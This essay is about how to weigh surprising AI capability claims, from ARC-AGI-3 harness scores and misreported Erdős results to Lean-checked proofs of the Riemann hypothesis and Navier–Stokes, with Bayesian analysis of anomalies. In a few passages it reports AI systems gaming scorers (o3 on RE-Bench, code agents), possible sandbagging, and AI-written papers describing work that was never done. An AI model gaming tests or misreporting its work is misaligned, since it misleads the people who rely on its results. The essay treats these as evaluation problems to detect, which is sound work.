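ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

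The model still plays the games itself in the second harness, the Provider Adapter. As ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, this harness preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long. Under the Standard harness, Astra had only the notes it had chosen to write down. With its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

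Both figures are accurate, but many people compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage made this comparison without a warning. Those two scores are 92 points apart, but the gap is 55 points when both scores come from the Standard harness. The mismatch exaggerated the jump, but most of the jump was real, so a sceptic would have been wrong to dismiss the whole result as a product of the harness.

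Sometimes the harness, the software that connects a model to a test, supplies part of the ability. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness that let it write and run its own programs. For a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote programs that solved the maze and modelled the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who played the games for comparison had no such help. A buyer who will use the tools anyway may care most about the combined score.

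### Found answers reported as discoveries

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom's website lists them and marks which are open. In October 2025 Mark Sellke, another mathematician, reported that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open" and had made progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

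Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted his post.

Sellke's wording was accurate, and the error arose when Weil changed "listed as open" to "previously unsolved". Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own. That exaggerates in the other direction, since Bloom's account is that GPT-5 found references. Finding ten papers that the list's keeper had missed is a useful ability, but a different one from proving ten new theorems.

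Checking the mathematics, even by machine, would not have caught this error, because the solutions in the papers could all be correct. To find it, someone had to search the literature or ask the person who knew what the label meant. A problem's wording also needs checking. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes wrote ambiguously and that Bloom had to decide on the most sensible version, so a solver could settle an easier question than the one Erdős had in mind. Epoch AI has since built a more formal benchmark around the list, with 1,217 problems at launch, 652 of them unsolved.

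### Errors that hide an ability

Two months before Astra's result, OpenAI had looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness, which discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol had to work out the game again each time, and once the record grew long enough, it could no longer see its earliest moves. On the public games, the same model scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% when the harness kept its reasoning and summarised old moves.

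OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* calls OpenAI's general point fair but notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% in the plain harness and would probably also do better in Anthropic's own software. Sol's 38.3% also came from the public games, where Sol did better than its overall 7.8% even in the official harness. The experiment is good evidence that the official score understated what Sol could do, but it does little to show that Sol was better than Opus 5.

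Faulty questions can also hide an ability. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to repair 500 real software faults, and test programs check each repair. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 problems are about a sixth of the benchmark, so a programmer who repaired every fault correctly could have scored as low as 84%.

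The same audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The benchmark can therefore understate a model's ability because of bad tests and overstate it because of leaked answers, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. A model that scores well above 84% may have been lucky in how it wrote its repairs, or it may have memorized the repairs that the tests expect.

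A model might also underperform on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review helped METR judge deliberate underperformance unlikely, and it also exposed many cases of cheating. The same check can therefore help catch both underestimates and overestimates of capability.

Samuel Bowman warned in his 2022 paper *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers were overcorrecting for hype. They cited the failures of old, weak systems as if the best systems of the time shared them, and so made false claims about the technology's limits. His examples are out of date, but the mistake is still easy to make. Someone who took Sol's 7.8% as the limit of what language models could do in unfamiliar games would have held a background theory that was partly a product of two settings. Astra's result would then have seemed to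 conflict with that theory more than it did.

### How often the reports are wrong

The calculation in the previous section requires an estimate of the chance of error. Researchers have measured some error rates, but none for capability announcements in general. In 2025, METR's Sydney Von Arx and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model exploited the scoring in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. That rate covers one model on one benchmark, and a developer who reads the transcripts can remove those runs before publishing a score.

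In a larger test reported by Inc. Russia, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Of the 135 papers the systems produced, 114 failed checks of scientific integrity, most often because they described work the system had not done. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers, and human scientists agreed with its quality assessments in only about two thirds of cases. Eleven of Astra's own 15 papers passed, as did six of Sol's and four of Claude Opus 5.5's. The other six systems produced no papers that passed.

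Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that an agent has some ability, and the agent then writes that it has displayed it. If 84% of agents without the ability would write the same thing (114 of 135 is 84%), the report raises her probability only to about 6%. With Astra's failure rate of 27%, it rises to about 16%. She would be wrong to rely on either figure, because a paper can fail an integrity check over a minor step and still be right about its main result. The papers behind these rates were also unchecked write-ups by the systems themselves, whereas people at a company have usually looked at a result before they announce it.

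Widely publicized reports probably contain more errors than the average report, because a mistaken result that looks spectacular reaches far more readers than one that looks ordinary. But publicity also attracts critics. Sakana's claim and Weil's were both debunked within days, so waiting a week is one of the easiest checks.

The measured rates still help set a range. For an agent's unaided account of its own work, the chance of a serious error is in the tens of percent, so a reader who assumed 1% would be much too trusting. These studies don't support a rate anywhere near the tens of percent for a score that an outside group obtained on private questions, with a stated harness and a fixed number of attempts. A sceptic who applies the 84% to such a score is counting errors that the test was designed to prevent.

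### Which checks remove which errors

Running the same test again is the commonest form of confirmation, but it leaves most of these errors in place.

| Error | A check that removes it | A check that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Answers seen in training | New questions written after the training data ended | More runs on the old questions |
| Exploiting the scorer | Reading the solutions; scoring them with a second test that the system cannot reach | Running the same scorer again |
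| Best of several attempts | A fresh run, with the number of attempts fixed beforehand | An audit of the published run alone |
| Unequal harnesses | Both models in the same harness | A repeat of the new model's score |
| Found answers taken for discoveries | A search of the literature | A check that the answers are correct |
| Faulty test items | Expert review of the answers marked wrong | A larger set of items from the same source |
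| Settings that hide an ability | A run with the developer's recommended settings | More runs in the plain harness |

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applies the check on scoring to thousands of agent runs. The agents improved their programs using one set of tasks, and the researchers scored the programs on other tasks that the agents could not see. A program that improves on the visible tasks but not on the hidden ones has exploited the scorer.

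Human judges are harder to exploit than a fixed program, and they can grade work that no program can score. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But expert judgement is slow, and the shadow evaluations covered only two papers.

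The easiest way to check the 70% score that the invented company announced is to ask how many attempts the model had at each question and what harness it used, since five attempts instead of one could account for nearly all of the jump. Reading a few dozen of the written answers would take an afternoon and might expose a faulty grader. Writing new questions of equal difficulty would take the most work.

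## Results that can be checked without trusting the claimant

Anyone with a mathematical proof can check it without knowing how its author found it. The author may be careless or own shares in the company whose software helped, but neither affects whether each step follows from earlier ones. A good enough check can therefore make an error very unlikely, and a reader then has to accept the result even if she thought it was years away. Two claims to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, made eight years apart, show how important that check is.

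The hypothesis is about the Riemann zeta function, which takes a complex number (a point on a plane) and returns another. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the others lie on a single vertical line, where the first coordinate is ½. Their positions determine how far the number of primes below a given number differs from the usual estimate. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that by 2021 two mathematicians had confirmed by computer that trillions of these zeros are on the line. After that, few people would have been surprised to learn that the hypothesis is true, but both claims were surprising because they implied that somebody could prove it.

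### Atiyah's fifteen lines

In September 2018 Michael Atiyah, one of the most honoured mathematicians of his time, presented a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum. People had been producing false proofs of it for more than a century, and anyone who knew only that had good reason to doubt this one. But Atiyah supplied two short papers, so readers could look for a mistake themselves.

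The physicist Luboš Motl (2018) published a critique the same day, *Nice try but I am now 99% confident that Atiyah's proof of RH is wrong, hopeless*. The proof was 15 lines long. Atiyah supposed that some zero was off the critical line, took the lowest such zero, and used a new "Todd function" to deduce that the zeta function would then be zero everywhere, which is false. Motl doubted that any function could have the properties Atiyah needed.

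Motl then asked whether Atiyah's argument used anything special about the zeta function, such as its connection with primes, a test he thought would rule out 90% of hopeless attempts. He wrote down an altered zeta function, replacing four zeros on the line with four placed symmetrically off it. As he read the argument, it implied that no such function could exist, yet he had just defined one.

The record of failed attempts lowered the prior probability that Atiyah's proof was correct, but Motl also used it to decide where to look for a flaw. The second use was more valuable, because a single counterexample can show that a proof is wrong, which no number of earlier failures can do. Mathematicians never accepted the proof.

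### Alpöge's 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with an internal version of the company's model Claude. Sceptics had several reasons to doubt the claim. Just a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Anthropic was going public the same week as the announcement (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1 Million Prize*, 2026). Alpöge published a four-page note but no readable proof. He also mentioned a write-up of more than 250,000 pages, a figure he later called a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

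However, he released the whole argument as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* explains that Lean has two parts. A large program translates what a person or an AI wrote into a very basic logical language, and a small program called the kernel checks the translated proof step by step. Nobody has to trust Claude or the large program to reason correctly, because the kernel should reject any step that doesn't follow.

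Human referees can't offer this much certainty about very long proofs. Xataka gives the example of the 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years checking it and were "99% sure" it was correct. Thomas Hales, who co-wrote the proof, then led a project to check it by computer, which took from 2003 to 2014.

Even so, a proof can pass Lean and still not prove what its author announced. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask of any such proof on 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's announcement, so he couldn't have tailored them to it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement issued on 21 November, answered all four. (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.)

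Buzzard asks first whether the formal statement has the right meaning. Alpöge used the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a point *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the points −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the first coordinate of *s* is ½. (The exception for 1 is a technicality, since the zeta function has no value there but Lean gives every function some value everywhere.) A number theorist can read that in a minute, though she also has to check the definition of the zeta function behind it.

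In May 2025 a newcomer to Lean's chat forum announced a full formalization of a statement equivalent to the hypothesis (González, 2025, in *MENTA v6*). Five minutes later a reader pointed to a line in the code labelled as a stub, or placeholder, for the zeta function. Lean's kernel can't detect that kind of faulty definition, because a proof about a placeholder may still be valid.

The second question is whether the code compiles in Lean without errors. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library within a day and got identical copies of the underlying proof. The third is whether the library proves the right statement rather than another with the same name. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem exactly.

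Buzzard's last question is whether the proof exploits a weakness in Lean. The simplest way to do this is to assume the result to be proved. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that an author can declare extra axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, or write "sorry" where a step is missing. A single command lists all the axioms a theorem depends on. Rubinstein (2026), of the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the library's five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

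A subtler proof might exploit a bug in the kernel, and Hindustan Times notes that Lean has had bugs. Other programmers have therefore written independent kernels, often in other languages. When two such kernels disagree, they expose bugs that neither would have caught alone, according to slides from Lean (2026). One called nanoda, written in Rust, found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that Alpöge's results rest on. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran it in about 28 minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. A third kernel, lean4lean, hit its computation limit in five of the 175,187 files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

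As with the ten witnesses to a miracle, agreement among these kernels is strong evidence only if they would not all make the same mistake. *Lean4Lean* (2024) concedes that Lean isn't the best language for an independent checker of Lean. Even kernels written in different languages would share any flaw in Lean's logic. Two further checkers, con-leche and con-ron, address this problem. Their makers have formally proved, assuming ordinary set theory, that the checkers cannot accept a false proof.

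All the checkers would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, so Sutherland checked whether the proof would yield other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. A proof about a placeholder would probably fail that test.

Suppose a reader had given a genuine proof in November 2026 one chance in 10,000, and a false announcement like Alpöge's one chance in 100. The ceiling formula gives odds of 100 to 1 against him. If the checks cut the chance of an undetected error to one in ten million, the odds become 1,000 to 1 in his favour. A reader ten times as sceptical about AI would still get 100 to 1 in his favour. These figures are illustrative, but Xataka reports that Sutherland told Scientific American the chance of a problem was approximately zero.

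On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. Rubinstein reports that all six kernels he tried accepted it. The shorter version rewrites the same argument, so it isn't a fully independent proof. But if the original had relied on an obscure bug buried in 17 million lines, such a drastic rewrite would probably have lost it.

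### What the Clay Mathematics Institute is waiting for

The Riemann Hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 22 November the institute's website still listed it as "Unsolved", according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The prize rules require a solution to appear in a suitable publication, then wait at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians. A two-day-old proof could not have met those conditions, so the listing is not evidence of doubt about the proof.

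In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance. It raised no objection to the proof, but it expects reaching "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. It hasn't decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from before AI. The institute has since moved the problem from "Unsolved" to "Active", according to HeadTopics' summary of a report by the Japanese site Gigazine.

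People are still far from understanding the proof. Rubinstein's guide to it, written with help from three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. The guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 intermediate claims but doesn't fully prove any of them, so for now a reader has to rely on the Lean version. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was excited by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and he noted that nobody yet fully understands it. A reader who doubts that anyone can explain why the hypothesis is true can still be nearly certain that it is.

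### A valid proof of a weaker statement

Somebody also has to compare the statement the computer checked with the one in the headlines. Alpöge announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis too, and his library proves it for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. But unwire.hk points out that this doesn't cover every broader version of the conjecture. A report that he had settled all of them would be wrong, even though every line of his code is valid.

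A claim in November 2026 about another prize problem, Yang–Mills, had a more serious gap of this kind. Solving this particle physics problem requires constructing a quantum version of the Yang–Mills equations in four-dimensional space-time, for each of a large family of symmetry groups, and proving that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. The computer checked a weaker statement, so the proof can be entirely correct and the prize problem still open.

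Listing the axioms doesn't reveal such a gap. If an author can't prove a fact the proof needs, he can make it a condition of the theorem and prove only "if this fact holds, then so does the conclusion". Lean will report no extra axioms, because the fact is a hypothesis of the theorem rather than an axiom. The weaker theorem may still be a real advance, so it is sensible to accept it and reject only the claim to have solved the prize problem.

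### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The official problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them would settle it. Statements A and B are that a smooth flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Statements C and D are that a smooth flow can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force.

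On 1 September 2026 people at OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. Doubting it would have been right, because there was no proof to check. The rumour came from the work of Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had shown that breakdown can occur in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (a fluid's internal friction).

Their result still made a solution to Navier–Stokes look closer. When it came out, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that he saw no fundamental obstacle to extending the methods, according to RMF24's *AI pomogła zbliżyć się do rozwiązania słynnego problemu matematycznego*, but Camilla Nobili of the University of Surrey thought repeating the same techniques would not be enough. So expert opinion was divided shortly before OpenAI's announcement and gave no strong reason to dismiss such a claim.

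OpenAI published its proof on 8 September. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the rumour prompted the company to try an unreleased model on all the open Millennium problems. A group of about 10,000 AI agents, working at the same time and exchanging messages, reached a proof of versions C and D about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

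The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the proof a milestone but said only that a major problem "may finally have been resolved". Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, later said that community members had run the proof through checkers they had built themselves, and that it had passed (Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*).

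By then the argument was about what OpenAI had proved. The fluid in its proof breaks down under an outside force designed to cause the breakdown, and Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* reports that mathematicians care most about whether a fluid can break down without one. They have a good point, but versions C and D of the Clay Mathematics Institute's problem allow such a force. If the proof is correct, it settles the problem as the institute wrote it and leaves the unforced question open.

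On 20 November, hours after the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster published a claimed proof that breakdown can occur with no outside force. Nobody outside their team had checked it when Hindustan Times reported on it. In early December, UA.News relayed a BBC report in *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, writing that OpenAI's proof had not yet been verified with the same confidence as the Riemann proof. The evidence supports that comparison, since De Moura's remark is encouraging but weaker than the detailed logs several teams have published of their checks on the Riemann proof.

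Buckmaster and OpenAI also disputed where the ideas came from. According to Globes, Buckmaster accused OpenAI of trying to beat him to publication and suspected it of using his data without permission. OpenAI denied this. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, that it accessed no specific user's data to solve the problem, and that the proofs differ significantly. It says it can't rule out, but thinks it unlikely, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

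Lean can't settle this dispute, because it checks a proof the same way whoever had the idea. The evidence would have to come from OpenAI's training data and access records. The answer affects the capability claim as well as credit. If the model had picked up a central idea from Buckmaster's conversations, the theorem would still be true, but it would be weaker evidence that the model can come up with such ideas.

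### What a checked theorem leaves open

Lean supports the mathematics in these two proofs, but readers depend on Alpöge's and OpenAI's reports for what the AI did. Anyone who concludes from the proofs that AI can now solve the hardest problems in mathematics by itself is therefore relying partly on those reports.

Both accounts describe substantial human help. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and chose the general direction. Near the end, by his own account, Claude was far ahead of him and suggested important ideas in areas he had not mastered. At OpenAI, people chose the problems and gave different versions of Navier–Stokes to different groups of agents. After nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem about the Euler equations in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution to build on. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding system,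 to share each group's most useful ideas with the others. The agents may have done nearly all the mathematics, but nobody has shown that they would have succeeded without this guidance.

The proof also doesn't show how much it cost to produce. OpenAI reports that the Navier–Stokes work took about 130 billion output tokens (fragments of text). Kristjan Port, in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, cites an outside estimate of $10 million or more for computing and electricity. A university department that hopes to use such a system needs to know the cost as much as it needs to know that the proof is valid.

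Selective reporting doesn't undermine a proof as it does a benchmark score, because a proof found on the fiftieth attempt is as valid as one found on the first. The number of attempts matters only for claims about reliability. OpenAI ran its system on every open Millennium problem and announced a solution to one. One solution is weak evidence that the system "can solve Millennium problems", but the result isn't a fair measure of how often it fails either, because staff took agents off the other problems partway through.

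Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the proof is new. Somebody has to search the literature for that, as the 2025 correction of OpenAI's Erdős claim showed.

### Whether an older model could have done it

Someone who cites a proof as evidence of a sudden jump in ability is also claiming that earlier models couldn't have found it, but often nobody has tried them. In 2026 an AI-generated disproof of a geometry conjecture by Erdős looked like evidence of such a jump, until a mathematician reportedly reproduced it with a model that was already publicly available. If that report is right, the disproof is still correct and impressive, but some of the ability existed before anyone noticed it.

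The missing piece is a control, a run in which everything stays the same except the model. Without one, a larger effort can look like a better model. Imagine an older model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem at each independent attempt. Ten attempts would succeed about 1% of the time. With 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%.

This formula doesn't describe OpenAI's agents, because they shared their work, but a large enough group might still achieve what a single agent almost never would. A fair control for the Navier–Stokes proof would be to run GPT-6 Astra with the same number of agents, the same time and the same hints. OpenAI reports no such run. It says the new model is significantly more capable than Astra, and its other benchmarks may well show that, but we can't tell from the proof alone how much of the success came from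 the model and how much from the scale of the effort.

If the control is run after the result is public, the older model may find the published proof online, or the person writing the prompt may accidentally give away the main idea. Even knowing that a conjecture is false helps, because nobody then wastes time trying to prove it. The reproduction of the Erdős result could have had this advantage, so it doesn't establish that the public model would have found the disproof a month earlier without that help. A better control would use a model trained before the result came out, with no internet access and a prompt that leaves open whether the conjecture is true.

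One clean success by the older model would show that the ability isn't new. Failure is harder to interpret. A model that solves the problem in one attempt out of ten will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, and it takes 29 straight failures to bring that chance below 5%. For a success rate of 1 in 1,000, it takes about 3,000. At $10 million an attempt, nobody will run that many attempts on Navier–Stokes, though a developer could do so on easier problems that cost a few dollars each.

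## Whether the report or the theory should give way

A reader may check a surprising report, find no fault in it, and still believe the theory it conflicts with. Astronomers faced this problem twice in the nineteenth century. Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory of gravitation predicted, so they supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune within a degree of the predicted place. Mercury's orbit was also turning faster than Newton's theory predicted, by about 43 seconds of arc a century. Astronomers again supposed that there was an unknown planet, which they named Vulcan, but it doesn't exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity, published in 1915, accounts for the 43 seconds.

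Both times, the astronomers kept Newton's theory and blamed an assumption about which planets exist. Psychologists usually treat such resistance to contrary evidence as a flaw in reasoning, but Gershman (2019) cites Neptune as proof that it can also lead to discoveries. It is hard to tell in advance whether resistance will lead to a discovery or turn out to be a mistake.

### Duhem's problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained in 1906 why an observation alone can't settle the matter. An astronomer who uses Newton's theory to predict where Saturn will appear tonight, and then checks, must also make assumptions about the masses of the other planets, the bending of light in the Earth's atmosphere and the reliability of the telescope. If the theory and these auxiliary assumptions together imply a result that doesn't occur, at least one of them is false, but logic alone doesn't show which.

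Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, quotes Duhem's point that when a prediction fails, the experiment shows only that "there is at least one error" among the propositions used to make it. A physicist who blames one of them is relying on all the others, so his conclusion is only as good as his confidence in them.

The invented company's 70% score raises the same problem. Someone who concludes that the trend has broken is assuming that the test is sound and comparable with the earlier ones. The other conclusion, that the questions leaked, relies on the trend.

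### Kuhn and Lakatos on living with anomalies

Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists nearly always work within a shared framework, which he called a paradigm, and treat a conflict with it as a puzzle to solve. Every paradigm has unsolved puzzles, so a scientist who stopped to question the framework at each one would get little done. Kuhn added in a later essay, published in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970), that in ordinary research a failure reflects on the scientist rather than on the theory.

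Kuhn argued that scientists begin to lose confidence in a paradigm when an anomaly bears on the field's basic assumptions, blocks a practical use, or remains unsolved by the best researchers for a long time. Even then, they give up the paradigm only when they have another to replace it. Kuhn denied that there is an exact point at which defending the old paradigm becomes illogical.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted a firmer standard. He described a research programme as a hard core of principles that its supporters refuse to give up, surrounded by auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, as happened with Neptune. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures.

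One of his examples is William Prout's proposal of 1815 that the weight of every atom is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5 times hydrogen's. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples, but a century of better purification didn't remove the discrepancy. Chemists then discovered that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37. The measurement was right and Prout was nearly right. The mistake was to assume that a chemically pure sample contains only one kind of atom.

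Because a programme can recover like this, Lakatos denied that there is any "instant rationality", and he allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating programme if they were honest about its record. Critics, notably Paul Feyerabend, objected that a standard with no time limit forbids nothing. Lakatos answered that journals could still reject the programme's papers and foundations could refuse to fund it. That is a policy for allocating scarce resources, and it does not settle how probable the theory is.

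Both men held that a good account of rationality has to fit the history of science, which makes them historicists in the sense given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*. Dorling tried to calculate how far a reader should lower her confidence when a particular report conflicts with a particular theory, which a description of how successful scientists behaved doesn't show.

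### Dorling's calculation for the Moon

Since ancient times the Moon has been running very slowly ahead of its expected position. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained the whole effect, and astronomers took this as a triumph for Newton. In 1853 John Couch Adams found a mistake in the calculation, and the corrected version explained only about half the effect. Astronomers hardly doubted Newton. They blamed the assumption that nothing else affected the figures much, which most of them had thought plausible. Friction from the tides, for instance, slows the Earth's rotation, so days become longer and the Moon covers more of its orbit in each.

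The philosopher Jon Dorling argued in 1979 that this reaction, which looks like favouritism, follows from Bayes' rule. He guessed that an astronomer of the time would have given a probability of 90% to Newton's theory and 60% to the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar influences were negligible. He treated the two as independent.

If Newton's theory and the auxiliary are both true, the observed motion can't happen. If the auxiliary is false, some unknown influence is at work, and Dorling put the chance that it would produce the observed motion at 1 in 20, whether or not Newton was right. If Newton was wrong and there was no such influence, a rival theory has to explain the motion. Nearly all the serious rivals explained it no better than Newton's did, so Dorling assumed that only a fiftieth of the rivals' total probability belonged to theories that predicted the Moon would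 speed up at all. He gave those theories the same 1 in 20 chance of predicting the right amount.

Dorling noticed in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982) that the factor of 1/20 appears in every case that can produce the motion, so it cancels out.

| Possibility | Prior probability | Relative chance of the observed motion | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton right, other influences negligible | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
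| Newton right, other influences matter | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Newton wrong, other influences negligible | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 1/50 | 0.0012 |
| Newton wrong, other influences matter | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.4012. Those for cases where Newton's theory is true total 0.36, so its new probability is 0.36/0.4012, or 89.7%, almost unchanged. Those for cases where the auxiliary assumption is true total only 0.0012, so its probability falls from 60% to 0.3%.

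The observation removes 0.54 of the original 0.90 probability of Newton's theory (60%) and 0.0588 of its rivals' 0.10 (59%). Because these proportions are nearly equal, the odds hardly change, and Newton's theory remains much more probable than its rivals.

Dorling showed that the better-supported assumption does not always survive. If the priors are swapped, so that Newton's theory starts at 60% and the auxiliary at 90%, Newton's theory drops only to 56% while the auxiliary falls to about 7%. Newton's theory loses so little because hardly any rival could explain the motion if the auxiliary were true.

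Dorling contrasted this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Living standards rose, as most rival theories would have predicted, so the failed prediction seriously damaged Marx's theory.

A trend in test scores is closer to Marx's position than to Newton's. Suppose a reader thinks it 90% probable that the trend will continue and 90% probable that the company's test was fair. A faulty test could have produced the 70%, but so could an acceleration in progress, which is an obvious rival to the trend. If each would have produced that score, the probability that the trend continues and the probability that the test was fair both fall to 47%. If the acceleration were only 1/50 as likely as a faulty test to produce the score, as in the Moon case, the trend's probability would fall only to 88%. A prior as high as Newton's is therefore not enough to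 protect the trend.

### Rivals nobody has thought of

Dorling's 1/50 is an estimate of how well rival theories explain the data, and it has to cover theories that nobody has proposed. He said he had allowed for these. Others are less careful, and *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) shows what can go wrong.

They imagine an urn with a million billion balls. The most probable theory, at about one half, is that one ball is marked Z and the rest are marked A. Other theories replace A with B, C and so on up to Y, each half as probable as the one before. The last theory, with a probability of about 1 in 67 million, is that every ball is marked Z. Someone draws a ball at random, and it is marked Z.

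If she had left out the last theory as too improbable, her priors would have been off by less than one part in a million. But she would still think the A theory about 50% probable, because the remaining theories all made a Z equally surprising. With the last theory included, the probability of the A theory is about 1 in 30 million.

Fitelson and Thomason conclude that very improbable theories can safely be left out only if they also make the data improbable, or if at least one theory already under consideration makes the data reasonably probable. The Moon case meets the second condition, since Newton's theory with tidal friction makes the observed motion fairly probable. The 1/50 still matters, though it affects Newton's theory less than one might expect. If every rival had explained the motion perfectly, Newton's theory would have dropped to 78% and the auxiliary to 13%. With the priors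 swapped, however, the same assumption would have lowered Newton's theory from 60% to 13%, whereas keeping the 1/50 would have lowered it only to 56%.

The same warning applies to a reader who has ruled out leaked questions, a faulty grader and repeated attempts as explanations for a surprising AI result. If every explanation left on her list makes the result very improbable, she should go back to the ones she thought too unlikely to write down. These may include the model really having the ability, or a kind of error that nobody has seen before.

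### Strevens's alternative

Dorling's method requires an estimate of how probable the observation is if the theory is false, which is often hard to supply. In 2001 Michael Strevens proposed a way to do without it. He separates the damage that comes purely from the failure of the joint prediction from any other bearing the observation has on the theory. For the first part, one needs only the fact that the theory T and the auxiliary A are not both true. When the two are independent, this gives

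new P(T) = P(T) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(T) × P(A)).

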